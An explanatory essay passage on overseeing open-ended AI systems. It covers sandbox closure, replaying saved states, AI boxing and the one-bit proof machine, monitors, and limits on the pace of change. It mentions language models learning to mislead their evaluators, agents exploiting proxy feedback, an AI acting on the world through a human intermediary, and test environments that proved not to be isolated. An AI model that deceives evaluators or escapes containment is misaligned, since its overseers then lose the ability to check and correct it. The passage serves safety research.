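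The speed of change can be hard to foresee too. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues had their original agent spend 50 rounds trying to produce better graders of Olympiad math, and the median score stayed at zero. When they started with agents that had already evolved on reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, 50 rounds brought substantial gains. The zero exaggerates the difference, because the original agent's answers weren't in the required format. Still, an overseer who had tested only that agent would have greatly underestimated what its descendants could do.

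### What closure contributes

Closure can limit the damage from surprises even where it doesn't prevent them. A sealed agent can't learn contingent facts that it can't infer from its starting contents. If its outputs stay inside, it also can't act on the outside world. Hughes and colleagues consider open-ended systems more dangerous when they take immediate action. In a simulation, those actions change only the simulation. A fixed set of computers limits how much the agent can produce in a day, and the overseers can pause it while they review its output.

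Closure also makes behaviour repeatable, which it often isn't in the physical world. AI Impacts describes an idealized pinball machine in which the uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold with every bounce. After 12 bounces, an error the size of an atom has grown by a factor of about 244 million, to the size of the disks the ball bounces off. Nobody can predict the ball's path beyond that point, although the rules are simple and known. In a digital environment, overseers can save the exact state, including that of the random number generator, and replay from it as often as they like. Sheth and colleagues point out that researchers often can't reproduce an open-ended system's results because they can't recreate the feedback it received from its environment. A closed system mostly avoids this problem.

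In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) propose running an open-ended search for a while, making several copies of it, and letting each copy continue with different random choices. If the copies all end up with similar products, the search is fairly predictable at that level, even if its individual steps aren't. If the products differ widely, small accidents have large effects and long-range forecasts won't be very useful.

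Such tests can easily miss rare behavior. If each copy has a 1 in 200 chance of doing something harmful, there is about a 61% chance that none of 100 copies will do it. The results also apply only to the environment tested. Ecoffet and colleagues expect many of the near-term risks of open-ended search to come from agents that fail unexpectedly when they move from a simulation to the real world. They suggest training agents in one simulation and testing them in a second, more accurate one, but concede that this doesn't fully represent reality.

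All these benefits depend on the environment actually being closed. In 2026, some test environments that AI developers had believed were isolated turned out not to be.

### Safe but useless?

Developers could easily stop an AI from affecting the world by burying its computers in a dozen meters of concrete and never letting anyone near them. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, published on the If Anyone Builds It website for a book that Yudkowsky co-wrote, calls such an AI "safe, but useless." Developers want new medicines and technologies, so someone has to bring the AI's ideas out of the box. If the AI can talk only to a woman named Alice, who builds what it designs without fully understanding it, it can still act on the world through her.

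The same trade-off applies to novelty. If designers made an agent's world as simple as tic-tac-toe, they could foresee the agent's behavior, but the agent would discover nothing. Overseers also wouldn't need the agent to produce useful designs if they could already foresee all of them.

Yudkowsky considers one machine a near-exception to the rule that real-world domains are rich. People give it a statement chosen in advance, and it searches for a proof from the usual axioms of set theory. A separate verifier checks the proof, outputs only 1 or 0, and is then destroyed along with the proof. The machine's internal workings may be completely unforeseeable, but its overseers can list both possible outputs. A 1 means that the statement has a proof, while a 0 means only that the machine didn't supply a valid one.

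Arbital uses this machine to make "almost all" more precise. It says that any superintelligence with more complicated options than the machine's should have, from our point of view, at least a one-in-three chance of being cognitively uncontainable. The figure indicates how strong the claim is and isn't based on measurement.

Yudkowsky thinks the machine might well be safe but would achieve little. Researchers in his field seldom have an exact statement whose provability would settle something important. Most of their work is deciding what to prove. The machine would be more useful if it could propose theorems or show people its proofs, but it would then again have many ways to influence them.

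Many cases fall between one bit and unlimited influence. An agent that publishes proofs checked in Lean is much less predictable than the one-bit machine, but mathematicians can learn from its work without trusting it. *If Anyone Builds It* goes too far in claiming that safety disappears once people let an AI affect the world at all. How much safety they give up depends on what the output can do and how well they can check it. They give up much more with a new drug or machine, because no verifier can identify all its effects in advance. *If Anyone Builds It* adds that the argument now has little practical importance, since companies connect their AIs to the internet to make them more useful.

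### Living with surprises

Researchers who want the benefits of open-endedness therefore look for ways to oversee an agent that they can't fully predict. Hughes and colleagues want any such system to help its human observers understand what it produces. Other programs might explain what is happening inside the agent, or designers might make teaching people one of the agent's aims. A program that generated explanations would need to be able to explain anything the agent produced. Ecoffet and colleagues add that an open-ended search might invent new kinds of network, while existing methods for explaining networks often suit only particular kinds and require manual work. An explanation can also be persuasive but false. Sheth and colleagues cite evidence that language models can learn to mislead the people who evaluate them.

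People could also guide the search by choosing which products it builds on. Hughes and colleagues think this may be necessary for usefulness as well as safety, since an undirected system might produce obscure theorems or useless proteins. They want the system to bring unexpected and possibly important products to people's attention. But there may be far too many products for people to review. Sheth and colleagues mention that FunSearch, a system that evolves programs, needed about a million iterations to find a useful new method for packing items into bins. Checking each one for a minute would take one person about eight years of full-time work.

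Sheth and colleagues suggest screening everything with automatic monitors that take little compute, and passing doubtful cases to more capable monitors or to people. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest training models of human preferences to guide the search. But a monitor can pass on only the cases it classifies as doubtful, and a preference model is a form of proxy feedback that the agent may learn to exploit.

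Even good guidance works indirectly. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer of an open-ended search to someone who regulates an economy, because both set incentives without specifying the products. Evolution favored survival and reproduction, yet it produced people who use birth control. Human attempts to steer living things have had mixed results. Breeders made foxes tame in only 30 generations, but the cane toads that people released in Australia to control a pest had no effect on it and did great ecological damage. Ecoffet and colleagues offer few confident recommendations, because the existing evidence doesn't show whether the conflict between creativity and control can be resolved.

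They also propose testing whether a search can avoid dangerous discoveries altogether. The search would have to find good solutions in some categories without ever finding one in certain forbidden categories. This would be valuable where people know what to forbid, but it still requires them to list the dangers in advance, which was the original difficulty.

Limits on the pace of change don't require such a list. Sheth and colleagues suggest capping how much more complex or novel each product may be than the last. In the example of the growing backlog, cutting the agent's output from ten artifacts a day to two would let the overseer keep up, but it would also slow discovery. They describe this as a conflict among speed, novelty and safety, in which improving any two necessarily makes the third worse.

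That claim is too strong. A faster proof checker, for instance, could let a mathematical agent keep more discoveries and fewer errors. The main example given for it is OpenClaw, an AI agent that reportedly gained more than 300,000 users within 60 days, while its public library grew to more than 5,400 skills. A security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in the library. This example shows that growth can outpace security, but not that it must.

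Some risks may appear only when safe parts interact. Hughes and colleagues warn that two systems that are each open-ended alone might stop producing anything new when they interact, leaving people unable to respond to new problems. They want systems that become safer as they encounter failures, which requires the early failures to be small enough to recover from. Sheth and colleagues propose automatic overseers that evolve alongside the agent and may be open-ended themselves. Such an overseer might keep up with the agent better than a person could, but people would then have to foresee the overseer's behaviour.

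Others expect groups of agents to develop cooperative behavior without outside control. Sheth and colleagues reply that cooperation in a controlled setting may not last over a longer period or under fewer restrictions. They also consider the objection that nobody can constrain open-ended systems effectively, and that trying would destroy much of their value. They answer that safety research should come before deployment in high-stakes settings, but they would accept freer exploration in art or games.
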